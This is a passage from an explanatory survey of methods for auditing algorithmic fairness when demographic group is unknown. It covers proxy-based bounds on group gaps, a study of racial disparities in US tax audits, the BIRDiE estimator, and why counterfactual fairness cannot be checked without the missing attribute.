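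In the two-neighbourhood example, w is 0.7 in the high-income area, where the lender approves 73% of applicants, and 0.3 in the low-income area, where it approves 27%. The slope is 0.46/0.4, which gives an estimated gap of 115 points, although no real gap can exceed 100. Extending the line gives approval rates of 107.5% in a neighbourhood made up entirely of group a and −7.5% in one made up entirely of group b.

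The two estimates always have the same sign, and the weighted one is closer to zero:

weighted estimate = linear estimate × Var(w) / [P(A = a) · P(A = b)]

The multiplier is 1 if the proxies identify everyone's group and approaches 0 as they become uninformative. Here it is 0.04/0.25 = 0.16, so the weighted estimate is 0.16 × 115 = 18.4 points.

Elzayn and colleagues derive the error of each estimate:

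weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Ŷ, 1{A = a} | w)] / Var(1{A = a})

linear estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Ŷ, w | A)] / Var(w)

The covariance in the weighted formula, or same-proxy covariance, compares people from different groups who have the same proxy probability w. It is positive if members of a do better than members of b with the same w. Chen and colleagues' formula compared people with identical proxies, which is harder to estimate because few people share both a full name and a neighbourhood. The covariance in the linear formula, or same-group covariance, compares people from the same group who have different values of w. It is positive if people whose names and addresses are more typical of a do better than others in their own group.

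Their signs determine where the true gap lies.

| Same-proxy covariance | Same-group covariance | Where the true gap lies |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Between the estimates, above the weighted and below the linear |
| Negative | Negative | Between the estimates, below the weighted and above the linear |
| Negative | Positive | Below both estimates |
| Positive | Negative | Above both estimates |

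The two-neighbourhood lender falls in the third row. Its same-proxy covariance is −0.021, so the weighted estimate is 8.4 points too high. Members of both groups do much better in the high-income area, so the same-group covariance is +0.042, and the linear estimate is too high by 0.042/0.04 = 1.05, or 105 points. The true gap is 10 points, so an auditor who assumed it lay between the two estimates, 18.4 and 115, would be wrong.

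For the lender that instead favours group a by 10 points within each neighbourhood, both covariances are positive, and the true gap of 26.8 lies between the same two estimates. An auditor without labels can't tell these two lenders apart.

The auditor also can't settle the matter by assuming that the signs match. Both estimates are on the same side of zero, so any gap that falls between them is too, and the assumption already determines which group the lender favours overall.

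The method also works for equal opportunity if the auditor uses only people with Y = 1 throughout. But w must then be the probability of belonging to group a among people who qualify. A census doesn't provide this, and it will differ from the ordinary probability if the groups qualify at different rates.

### The test on voter files

In their test on voters in six southern states, Elzayn and colleagues used the 1,500 people of known race in each sample of 150,000 to check the signs of the covariances, then computed both estimates on the whole sample. They did this for demographic parity, equal opportunity, and the gap among people who did not vote.

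The resulting bounds contained the true gap in every case, allowing for sampling error, and almost always showed its direction. Results were similar for logistic regression and random forest models of turnout.

The bounds were up to 5.5 times narrower than those of Kallus and colleagues and 3.8 times narrower on average, but the average improvement still leaves them roughly 26 points wide. A better comparison is with an estimate from the 1,500 labelled voters alone. They were a random sample, so the interval for the demographic parity gap would have been about 12 points wide at most, if around a quarter of them were Black. Bracketing is more useful for measuring a gap when the labelled people are not a random sample, because the signs of the covariances may carry over to the whole population even if the size of the gap does not.

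### Racial differences in American tax audits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, had labels of this kind. They had about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had audited about 780,000. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated each main filer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people.

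To get race labels, they matched taxpayers by name and address to North Carolina's voter register, where most people state their race. They found a unique match for 47%, or about 2.5 million records. These are all registered voters in one state whose tax and voter records list the same address, so they are not a random sample of the country.

Here the gap is the audit rate of Black taxpayers minus that of everyone else, and w is the probability that a taxpayer is Black. Elzayn and colleagues had reasons to expect both covariances to be positive. Black adults are less likely to be married, and unmarried filers are audited more often over the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes, so Black taxpayers are likely to be audited more than others with similar names and addresses. Black Americans with more distinctively Black names also tend to be poorer, and audits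 are common at some low incomes. In the matched data, both covariances were positive, with p-values below 0.01.

| Taxpayers | Weighted estimate | Linear estimate | Gap in the matched data | The same, reweighted to resemble the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.81 points | 1.34 points | 0.84 points | 1.28 points |
| EITC claimants | 1.95 | 2.89 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| Everyone else | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

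The IRS audits only about 0.5% of returns, so the gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points means that it audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The bounds of Kallus and colleagues could not show which group had the higher rate.

The last two columns show that reweighting the North Carolina taxpayers raised their audit gap by about half but left both covariances positive, which is why it was wise to borrow only the signs. Inserting the reweighted covariances into the two formulas and solving for the national gap gives about 1.28 points with the weighted formula and about 0.99 with the linear one. The two estimates would agree if the matched taxpayers fully represented the country and the race probabilities were exactly right.

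Among people who don't claim the EITC, the same-group covariance was indistinguishable from zero, so the linear estimate isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound. The gap in the matched data was slightly larger than that estimate. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the bounds only for EITC claimants and for taxpayers as a whole.

They also repeated the covariance check with 2023 voter files from six other states. They could match only 23% to 39% of taxpayers there, but got similar results. The main conclusion would fail only if Black taxpayers fared very differently, relative to people with similar names and addresses, outside the matched data than inside it, which seems unlikely.

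Both formulas also assume that w is calibrated, meaning that 30% of people with w = 0.3 belong to the group. In North Carolina, the probabilities were roughly right overall but somewhat too low for EITC claimants. Regressing true race on w in the labelled subset and using the predictions in place of w corrects this. With this correction and the reweighted data, the bounds for all taxpayers widened to between 0.74 and 1.54 points.

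Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2025), in *Statistical Bias In Racial and Ethnic Disparity Estimates Using Bayesian Estimation*, linked tax data to recorded race and found that probabilities based on names and addresses overstate how likely non-white people are to be white and understate differences in the EITC between white and non-white taxpayers. Their 2024 working paper also found the audit gap among residents of certain tax-subsidised apartments across the country.

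### Why the audit gap arises

The IRS automatically selects most of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) returns it audits, without using race. Elzayn and colleagues attribute 70% to 73% of the overall audit gap between Black and non-Black taxpayers to different audit rates among EITC claimants, and most of the rest to Black taxpayers being more likely to claim the credit.

They then simulated other ways of choosing which claimants to audit, using returns the IRS had picked at random and examined almost line by line. Random selection matters because ordinary audits provide no data on people the IRS didn't audit. Each rule in this table selects about 1.45% of claimants for audit.

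| How the IRS chooses EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The racial gap in audits reverses depending on whether they target underpaid tax or overclaimed credits. The largest underpayments come mostly from people who hide business income, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Large overclaims of credits often involve a child who doesn't meet the rules, an error more common on Black claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure is one reason, since an unmarried person who lives with a partner's child and helps support them may not be allowed to claim that child.

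The racial audit rates in the table are themselves weighted estimates, but the linear estimates show the same reversal.

In the simulation, changing the target raised annual examination costs from $13 million to $134 million and the underpayments found from $2.3 billion to $4.1 billion. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues recommend moving at least partly towards total underpayment, though they expect the IRS would have to audit fewer EITC returns in the short term.

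### BIRDiE, which needs no labels

The linear estimator is exactly right if neither name nor address predicts the decision among people of the same group. This condition fails badly for the two-neighbourhood lender, because address strongly predicts approval. McCartan and colleagues' method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), compares surnames within the same place, so it can be used however strongly address predicts the decision. It needs only the surname assumption described earlier, that surname is unrelated to the decision among otherwise similar people of the same race.

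In the earlier example, comparing two surnames was enough to recover the true gap within the high-income area. Repeating the comparison in each area and averaging the results, weighted by where members of each group live, gives the overall gap.

With real data, a place may contain only a few people with each surname, and comparing them directly can give approval rates below 0% or above 100%. BIRDiE instead uses a statistical model that keeps every rate in range and can share information between places. It starts with the BISG probabilities and repeats two steps:

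1. Estimate each group's rate of favourable decisions from the current probabilities.
2. Update each person's probability using that person's decision.

Suppose the current estimated approval rates are 70% for group a and 80% for group b, and BISG gives an approved applicant a 50% probability of belonging to each. The updated probability that the applicant belongs to a is 0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8), or 46.7%. The steps repeat until the estimates converge.

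McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a million North Carolina voters. The share registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters.

| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| Recorded race | 54.6 points |
| Weighted | 24.1 |
| Thresholded | 32.5 |
| BIRDiE, separate rates in each place | 47.9 |
| BIRDiE, sharing information between places | 48.5 |

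BIRDiE removed about 80% of the weighted estimator's error without using anyone's recorded race. Knowing voters' addresses more precisely made little difference. McCartan and colleagues therefore advise analysts to worry more about whether the probabilities are calibrated than about classification accuracy.

To test the surname assumption, they sorted surnames into nine groups by origin. Surname group was still correlated with party after they accounted for race and location, but most of the correlations were around 0.01. Adding the groups to the model changed the estimated registration rates by 1 percentage point on average and 3.6 at most. This is reassuring for party registration in North Carolina, but it doesn't rule out failures elsewhere, such as the errors from married women's surnames.

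McCartan and colleagues then applied BIRDiE to 17.1 million tax returns from 2019 to estimate who benefits from the mortgage interest deduction. They had no recorded race to check the estimates against. The deduction lets American homeowners subtract mortgage interest from their taxable income, and it cost the government about $25 billion that year.

| Main filer | Share claiming the deduction | Average deduction among claimants |
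|---|---|---|
| White | 10.6% | $13,500 |
| Black | 6.5% | $9,700 |
| Hispanic | 4.6% | $13,000 |
| Asian | 12% | $17,300 |

Lower home ownership can explain why fewer Black filers claim the deduction, but it can't fully explain the Hispanic figure, which is 2.5 points lower than the share of Hispanic filers with mortgages would predict.

The Asian and Hispanic estimates warrant more caution than the others because surnames in these groups often indicate a family's country of origin, which broad racial categories don't capture, as noted earlier. If the race of some filers were known, an auditor could check whether surname predicts the deduction among filers of the same race in the same place.

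### Correcting for the errors in weak guesses

Labels can also show how often a guess is wrong. Let Â be a guessed group, eₐ the share of a's members whom the auditor labels b, and e_b the share of b's members whom the auditor labels a. If these error rates are the same for approved and refused applicants, then among approved applicants

share labelled a = (1 − eₐ) × share truly in a + e_b × share truly in b

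and therefore

share truly in a = (share labelled a − e_b) / (1 − eₐ − e_b)

The same formula holds among refused applicants.

Suppose the lender approves 300 of 500 people in group a and 200 of 500 in group b, and the guesses are wrong for 30% of each group. Then 270 of the 500 approved applicants and 230 of the 500 refused applicants are labelled a, so the measured gap in approval rates is 54% − 46% = 8 points. The correction estimates that group a makes up (0.54 − 0.3)/0.4 = 60% of approved applicants and (0.46 − 0.3)/0.4 = 40% of refused ones. That gives 300 approvals and 200 refusals in group a, and the gap is 20 points again. Guesses that are right only 70% of the time can therefore recover the gap exactly, but the correction multiplies any sampling error in the labelled shares by 1/0.4 = 2.5.

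The correction depends heavily on the assumption about error rates. In the earlier example, the lender had approved all 50 members of b who were mistaken for a, and the measured gap was 30.3 points when the true gap was 20. Applying b's overall error rate of 10% to approved and refused applicants alike gives a corrected gap of 33.3 points, which is even further from the true gap. The auditor needs separate error rates for approved and refused applicants, and therefore enough labelled people in each group to estimate them.

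*Weak Proxies Are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that needs no labels. It uses three different guesses of each person's group and infers their error rates from how often they agree. Two guesses are not enough because, with two groups, there are five unknowns (the share of people in one group, and two error rates for each guess), but the four possible combinations of guesses give only three independent frequencies. With three guesses, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies. Zhu and colleagues prefer weak guesses because accurate ones reveal more about the individual.

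The errors in the three guesses must be independent among people of the same group. Guesses based on surname and address may not meet this condition. A Black family with a surname held mostly by white people may also be more likely than other Black families to live in a mostly white area, in which case the two guesses will tend to be wrong together.

In health care, auditors often want to compare how frequently clinical software misses ill patients in each group. If the recorded or guessed group is sometimes wrong, the same correction applies, but the auditor now needs to know how often the group is wrong among ill patients the software caught and among those it missed. Even a sizable labeled sample may include few patients for estimating each of these rates. Suppose a hospital knows the true race of 1,500 patients, 10% of whom are ill, and a quarter of the ill patients belong to b. If the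 software misses a fifth of the ill patients in b, the auditor has only about eight people from which to estimate the group-label error rate for missed patients in b. Correcting A also doesn't correct errors in Y. One algorithm for allocating extra care contributed to racial disparities because it used patients' past use of health care as a stand-in for medical need.

### When the labelled subset is itself selective

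An auditor usually knows a person's group because that person answered a survey or matched an outside record. People with known groups may therefore differ from the rest of the population, which harms some methods that rely on this sample more than others.

| Method | What it takes from the labelled subset | Selection that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing the gap directly | The approval rate in each group | Recording depends on the decision within a group |
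| Recalibrating w | The true share of each group at each value of w | Recording depends on group among people with the same w |
| Bracketing | The signs of two covariances | Selection strong enough to change a sign |
| Correcting guessed labels | Error rates by group and decision | Recording depends on whether the guess is right |
| BIRDiE | Nothing | None |

Suppose the two-neighbourhood lender's survey reaches 90% of group a and 50% of group b, regardless of whether applicants were approved. Approval rates within each group and neighbourhood are unaffected, so both covariances keep their signs. But recalibration would go wrong, because group a would appear to make up 81% of the high-income area instead of 70%, and 44% of the low-income area instead of 30%.

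If whether people reply depends only on the decision, the signs are also preserved, because both groups' odds of approval are off by the same factor. The group that does better within a neighbourhood therefore still appears to do better.

The signs can change when the reply rate depends on the combination of group and decision. Suppose 80% of applicants reply, except for refused members of group a, of whom only 40% reply.

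| Neighbourhood | True approval rates, a and b | Approval rates in the labelled subset, a and b |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 70%, 80% | 82%, 80% |
| Low income | 20%, 30% | 33%, 30% |

Members of a now seem to do better than their neighbours in b, so the same-proxy covariance looks positive. Because the same-group covariance is also positive, the auditor would conclude that the bracketing conditions hold and report a gap of between 18.4 and 115 points, when the true gap is 10. Computing the gap directly from the subset would give 26 points, which is also wrong but would appear to confirm the bounds.

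To find the mistake, the auditor would have to track down some of the refused applicants who never answered. Collecting more replies of the same kind would not reveal it.

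## Why does counterfactual fairness fail when the attribute is unknown?

An auditor who doesn't know anyone's group can still put limits on the gap between groups, because the gap depends only on totals. But counterfactual fairness concerns one person's decision, and to work out what that decision would have been in another group, the auditor needs to know the person's actual group.

### From a record to a counterfactual

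Kusner and colleagues use a three-step procedure developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Infer the person's background factors U from their features X and their group A.
2. Replace A with the other group.
3. Recompute X from the new A and the same U, then recompute the decision.

Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score and approves anyone with 55 or more. Code A as 1 for group a and 0 for group b, and suppose that belonging to a raises the score by 10 points:

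X = 10A + U

An applicant has a score of 60, and the lender doesn't know which group this person belongs to.

| | If the applicant belongs to a (A = 1) | If the applicant belongs to b (A = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Background factor U | 50 | 60 |
| Score in the other group | 50 | 70 |
| Decision in the other group | Refused | Approved |
| Is the actual decision counterfactually fair? | No | Yes |

The lender's file is identical in both columns, so whether the approval violates the criterion depends only on the missing value of A. The first step of the calculation requires that value.

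The lender can still rule out some violations. With an effect of 10 points, switching an applicant's group changes the decision only for members of a who score at least 55 but less than 65, and for members of b who score at least 45 but less than 55. If 350 of 1,000 applicants score at least 45 but less than 65, between 0% and 35% of the decisions are violations.

Proxies can narrow this range. If the applicant with a score of 60 has a 70% probability of belonging to a, there is a 70% chance that the approval is a violation. Adding up such probabilities gives an expected number of violations. The probabilities have to take the score into account, though, because among people with the same surname and address, those with higher scores are more likely to belong to a. Even with a correct total, the lender wouldn't know which applicants it had treated unfairly.

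*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes two rates that summarise such violations: the share of refused people who would have been approved in the other group, and the share of approved people who would have been refused. In the example, only members of b can count towards the first rate and only members of a towards the second. In their survey of fairness methods for incomplete demographics, Wang and colleagues also conclude that such measures can't be applied directly when A is missing.

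Changing A while holding all other attributes constant, as the same survey describes the criterion, misses the 10 points that group membership adds to the score. The applicant would keep the score of 60 in either group. Any model that doesn't take A as an input, including the lender's, would therefore pass automatically, which makes the criterion the same as fairness through unawareness.

### Estimating the effect of A

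The auditor in the example also knew that the effect of A was 10 points. If the effect were 4 points, an applicant in group a who scored 60 would have scored 56 in group b, which is still enough for approval, so the approval would be fair.

Estimating the effect of A on scores requires comparing the two groups' scores, but an auditor without data on A sees only the combined distribution. Even if that distribution had two peaks 10 points apart, the peaks might correspond to applicants with and without coaching. The auditor would have to take the effect from a study that recorded A and assume it was the same for these applicants.

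If some people's groups are on record, the auditor can estimate the effect from them, but selective recording can bias the estimate. Suppose the lender has 300 applicants in each of the two groups, and each group is split equally among U = 20, U = 50 and U = 80. After announcing its decisions, the lender asks applicants for A. Only 40% of refused applicants in group b answer, compared with 80% of all other applicants.

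| Group and score | Applicants | Decision | Decision in the other group | A on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, 30 | 100 | Refused | Refused | 80 |
| a, 60 | 100 | Approved | Refused | 80 |
| a, 90 | 100 | Approved | Approved | 80 |
| b, 20 | 100 | Refused | Refused | 40 |
| b, 50 | 100 | Refused | Approved | 40 |
| b, 80 | 100 | Approved | Approved | 80 |

A third of all applicants would have had a different decision in the other group. The true average scores are 60 in group a and 50 in group b, but among people whose group is recorded they are 60 and 57.5, so the effect of group membership appears to be 2.5 points instead of 10. The auditor would therefore calculate that members of a who scored 60 would have scored 57.5 in b, and that members of b who scored 50 would have scored 52.5 in a. Neither decision changes, so the audit finds no violations.

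The estimate is wrong because the members of b who replied have unusually high values of U. A lender that tried to remove the effect of A from its scores would make the same mistake, subtracting 2.5 points from the scores of group a and leaving an advantage of 7.5 points.

If recording depended only on group, the averages and the estimated effect would be right, but the lender still couldn't tell whether a particular decision was fair without knowing that applicant's group.

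The same bias can arise when A is recorded for everyone in the data but the data cover only some people. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, discusses an example by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) in which a disability halves students' study time. The disabled students who still apply to law school are exceptional, but a counterfactual model may treat them as average. Silva, who co-invented counterfactual fairness, replies that a predictor can combine each applicant's actual grades with the grades they would have had in the other group. It would then rank a disabled applicant at least as high as another applicant with the same actual grades. That is true, but a model fitted only to applicants could still give the disabled applicant too little credit, because it would underestimate how much the disability lowers grades.

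This kind of selection is common. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) found selection bias in 85% of the benchmark datasets they examined. They show how to bound a fairness measure for a given amount of bias, but their method assumes that A is known.

### Using only what A does not affect

There is a partial escape, because a lender whose predictor uses only variables that A doesn't affect can skip all three steps.

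The lender must be able to observe the variables directly. In the score example, A doesn't affect U, so a decision based on U would be counterfactually fair. But the lender has to calculate U from X and A, and it doesn't know A.

The lender also needs a causal graph to know which variables A affects. A mistake in the graph can make an unfair predictor look fair. Suppose the lender assumes that race has no effect on where people live, and so uses postcodes freely. If the assumption is wrong, the lender won't find out from data that don't include race.

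Even with a correct graph, counterfactual fairness can permit decisions that look unfair. A person's surname at birth and their race both depend on their ancestry. In a graph with arrows from ancestry to both, changing someone's race leaves their surname unchanged, so a lender that penalised surnames common in group b would satisfy the criterion. Kusner and colleagues respond to such cases by reconsidering what A should include. They argue that if race is a protected attribute and the mother's race is one of its causes, the mother's race should be protected too. Silva stresses that the definition doesn't require this, and that it is a value judgement for whoever builds the model. The choice matters especially when A is missing, because the lender still has surnames.

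Since the full causal graph is often unknown, Zuo and colleagues try to learn as much of it as possible from data. Usually several graphs fit the data equally well, because a correlation between two variables doesn't show which causes the other. The researchers sort the variables by whether A affects them in all, some or none of these graphs. Only the variables in the last group are certainly safe to use.

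Sometimes one can tell that A affects a variable without knowing which path the effect takes. Suppose A is disability, and the data link it to both occupation and neighbourhood, each of which affects income. A dangerous job can cause a disability, and a disability can limit a person's choice of job, so the arrow between them could point either way. Suppose also that occupation and neighbourhood have no direct link. If both caused disability, the data would show a relationship between them only after one accounts for disability. Without that pattern, at least one arrow must point away from disability, so disability affects income in every graph that fits the data.

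Zuo and colleagues find that the uncertainty disappears if nothing else in the graph causes A, which is a common assumption for race and sex. One can then identify the variables that A affects as reliably as if the whole graph were known. This is because, unless effects cancel exactly, a variable is statistically related to A only if A affects it. This also requires no unrecorded common causes and no selection bias, which Zuo and colleagues assume because the algorithms for learning graphs work poorly otherwise.

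However, checking which variables are related to A requires data that include A. A lender could learn the graph from a dataset that records A, then use the safe variables for applicants whose group it doesn't know. Without such a dataset, the lender has to assume the graph.

Other methods reduce the need for a causal model by relying even more on A. In *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model*, Duong, Li and Xu (2023) train one model to compress each person's features and two more to predict the outcome from the compressed features. Only one of the two predictors also receives A. The compression model learns to keep predictions accurate while making the two predictors agree, so that adding A doesn't improve the prediction. Duong et al. report good fairness and accuracy on three standard datasets. But the two predictors can't be compared without A, because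 one of them needs it as an input.

### Sensitivity to unmeasured confounding

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, studied what happens when the causal model leaves out an unrecorded factor that affects two variables other than A. Their data record A for everyone. For law school applicants, the two variables are earlier grades and an entrance exam score, and a supportive family might raise both.

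They start with a model in which race affects grades and exam scores, grades affect exam scores, and nothing unrecorded affects both. For each student, they calculate the parts of the grades and exam score that the model does not explain, then predict first-year law school grades from those parts alone. If the model is correct, the prediction is counterfactually fair.

They then suppose the unexplained parts of grades and exam scores have some correlation p. For each value of p, they refit the equations and calculate what each student's grades and score would have been with a different race. They feed these into the original predictor and record the average squared change in its predictions. A large change means the predictor is unfair if the confounding is real.

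In the law school data, unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from 0, changed only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a small error in the model caused the first rise and numerical instability caused the second. Negative correlations produced less unfairness than positive ones.

Their second test used a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service to predict health from satisfaction with their job, manager and organisation. With three variables there are three correlations, so they searched for the combination that caused the most unfairness within a set limit. The pattern was similar to that in the first test.

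In both datasets the predictor stayed less unfair than ordinary models trained with or without race, even under strong confounding. The comparison is rough because Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary models by how far their predictions were from those of the counterfactually fair predictor, not by how much each model's own predictions changed when race was changed.

A missing attribute A is a harder problem than confounding. In the law school data, confounding is described by one unknown number, p, which is the same for all students, so an analyst can try every plausible value. When A is missing, there is a separate unknown for each person. The method can't start, because it has to subtract the effect of race from each student's grades, and that requires knowing each student's race.

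In the score example, an auditor could still apply part of this idea by varying the assumed effect of A instead of fixing it at 10 points. If experts agreed that the effect was no more than 5 points, only applicants with scores from 50 up to 60 could have received an unfair decision. This gives an upper bound on the number of violations, but the lower bound remains zero.

### Inferring a stand-in for A

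Several methods are meant to compensate for the missing A by constructing a substitute from the other data. Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2021) do this with SRCVAE in *Fairness without the sensitive attribute via Causal Variational Autoencoder*. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress each record into a few numbers and then reconstruct the record from them.

SRCVAE needs a causal graph that divides the features into those A affects and those it doesn't. In the Adult dataset on income, with sex as the hidden attribute, Grari and colleagues assume that sex doesn't affect race, age or native country but may affect education, type of work and the remaining features. The autoencoder learns numbers that, together with race, age and country, can reconstruct the remaining features and income. A penalty limits how much information these numbers share with race, age and country, and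 the resulting numbers are used as a stand-in for sex. Grari and colleagues then train a second model to predict income while keeping its predictions as unrelated as possible to the stand-in.

They tested SRCVAE on Adult and on a credit default dataset, using the true attribute only to check the results. On Adult, the ratio between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions (the lower divided by the higher) rose from 29.5% to 83.1%, with a slight loss of accuracy. At most levels of fairness, SRCVAE was more accurate than the other methods they tried that don't use the attribute. A method trained with the true attribute did better still.

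These tests measured demographic parity and equalized odds. Grari and colleagues say that their goal differs from counterfactual fairness, and they never calculate what would happen if a person were of the other sex.

Grari and colleagues' stand-in wouldn't suit that calculation anyway, because it can mix A with U. In the score example, the autoencoder would have only X to work with, and X contains both the 10 points from group membership and the applicant's background factor. To make its predictions unrelated to the stand-in, the lender might have to ignore the score altogether. Kusner and colleagues' method needs the effect of A separated from U, so that the lender can discard the first and keep the second. Grari and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that if the data lacked race, information about race would probably leak into the stand-in for sex. They prove that if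 the stand-in includes everything about A, then limiting its relationship with the predictions also limits A's relationship with them. Anything else the stand-in includes can make the predictions less accurate.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes*, aim more directly at counterfactuals. Their method, Fairwos, is for models that classify people partly by their connections to others, such as friends on a social network. It has three main steps:

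1. Train a network without A to predict the outcome, and treat the few numbers into which it compresses each person's data as "pseudo-sensitive attributes".
2. For each person and each of these attributes, find the most similar people who have the same actual or predicted outcome but a different value of the attribute.
3. Train the final model to represent the person and these matches in nearly the same way.

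Fairwos uses real people as matches because changing someone's race without changing their income or postcode could produce a person who is unlikely to exist. But the matches are different people with their own background factors, so comparing them doesn't test counterfactual fairness. Also, none of the pseudo-sensitive attributes is guaranteed to correspond to race or sex.

The tests used six datasets in which the true attribute was available for checking. This table gives the demographic parity gap on each, in percentage points, for one of the two network types tested.

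| Dataset | Hidden attribute | Ordinary model | Fairwos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants on bail | Race | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Credit card users | Age | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| Slovak social network, first sample | Region | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| Slovak social network, second sample | Region | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| NBA players | Nationality | 28.3 | 10.2 |
| Twitter users | Gender | 28.6 | 25.2 |

Fairwos reduced the gap on every dataset, usually modestly, and accuracy was mostly similar or better. The large improvement for basketball players comes from a dataset of only 403 people, a quarter of them in the test set. Switching the ordinary model to the other type of network reduced that gap almost as much, to 11.7 points, although accuracy fell by 7 points. For the defendants, the equal opportunity gap rose slightly, from 3.4 to 3.9 points.

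Wang and colleagues classify Fairwos as a counterfactual fairness method in their survey, but these experiments measured only group gaps and accuracy. A direct test would use simulated people for whom the decision under each group is known, hide the demographic attribute A from the method, and count how many decisions change when a person's group is switched.

*Adaptation and Generalization for Unknown Sensitive Factors of Variations* (2021) applies a counterfactual test to hidden factors inferred from the data. The method changes each factor and checks whether the prediction changes. A developer then has to judge whether a factor plausibly corresponds to a sensitive attribute. This could reveal a problem nobody had thought to look for, but a prediction that depends on an unnamed factor doesn't necessarily depend on race.

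In *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) infer a hidden cause of A instead of a substitute for A. Their method, EXOC, adds to the causal graph a variable that affects both A and the outcome. They report that it improves counterfactual fairness on simulated and real data. But EXOC learns from data that include A, so it doesn't solve the problem of a missing attribute. As with ancestry and surnames, the predictor is also allowed to use the hidden variable because A doesn't affect it, even if it reveals a lot about A.

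### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are equivalent in practice. If so, much of this difficulty would disappear, because an auditor could test counterfactual fairness by measuring the demographic parity gap, using the bounds, proxies and labelled subsets that already exist for that purpose.

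They first show that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. If changing A never changes anyone's decision, and background factors have the same distribution in both groups, then both groups must receive favourable decisions at the same rate. Silva agrees that this holds in the simplest case, where A is related to other variables only through its effects. The implication can fail if the predictor uses a cause of A, such as ancestry, or if the auditor allows A to affect decisions through some routes but not others.

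*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, assuming no confounding. Berkeley admitted a higher share of men than of women, largely because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. This violates counterfactual fairness if sex affects the choice of department, even if each department treated men and women alike.

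The dispute is about the converse, that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define its output as the person's background factor. Demographic parity makes this output independent of A, as a background factor should be. A predictor that returns the background factor gives the same result whatever A is, so it is counterfactually fair.

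Silva objects that calling something a background factor doesn't make it one. A real background factor is part of the process that produced the person's data, and it has to stay the same when A changes. The construction doesn't ensure that the predictor's output would stay the same.

In Silva's counterexample, scores are normally distributed with an average of 60 in group a and 50 in group b, and a standard deviation of 10 in each. The lender approves everyone who scores above their own group's average. This approves half of each group, so the gap in approval rates is zero. Whether the decisions are counterfactually fair depends on how the scores each person would get in the two groups are related. If being in group a rather than b adds exactly 10 points to everyone's score, each person stays the same distance from their group's average and no decision changes. If the correlation between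 the two scores is 0.5, a third of applicants would get a different decision in the other group, and if it is 0, half would.

No experiment can reveal this correlation, because nobody can be observed in both groups. Any claim that demographic parity is enough therefore includes a causal assumption, stated or not.

Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge earlier work showing that a predictor with demographic parity may fail counterfactual fairness once someone specifies the causal model. Their own result applies when only the predictor is given and one can choose the causal model freely. The mathematical disagreement is therefore smaller than the titles suggest, but Silva is right about what matters for an audit. An auditor wants to know how decisions would change in the real world, and a lender that could choose its own causal model could pass any audit in which its decisions satisfied demographic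 parity. Even so, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) treats the equivalence of the two criteria as established, and rejects counterfactual fairness partly for that reason.

Rosenblatt and Witter also found that two simple methods for achieving demographic parity did better on fairness, accuracy and speed than three algorithms attributed to Kusner and colleagues. Silva points out that one of the three differs from what Kusner and colleagues had proposed, which was to use only variables that A doesn't affect. Rosenblatt and Witter thought almost no such variables exist, so they used every variable except A, which is fairness through unawareness.

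An audit that compares approval rates can therefore detect counterfactual unfairness but cannot rule it out. If nothing confounds the effect of A, a gap between the groups proves that some decisions are not counterfactually fair, and the size of the gap is the minimum share of such decisions. The lender that approves 60% of group a and 40% of group b would have decided differently for at least 20% of its applicants had they been in the other group. The share could be as high as 100%, if everyone who would be approved in a would be refused in b and vice versa. Approval rates alone cannot narrow this range, even when the lender knows everybody's group. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, 2025) develops a way to bound counterfactual measures using data and causal assumptions, and applies it to the COMPAS reoffending scores, where race, age and sex are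 on record.

When A is missing, the auditor has to use whatever bounds are available on the gap between groups. If the bounds include zero, the minimum share of violations is also zero, and the auditor can't establish a violation. Bounds that exclude zero can still establish one. For racial differences in American tax audits, the gap was at least 0.81 percentage points. If nothing confounds the effect of race, at least 0.81% of taxpayers would have had a different audit decision had their race been different, though nobody can identify which ones.

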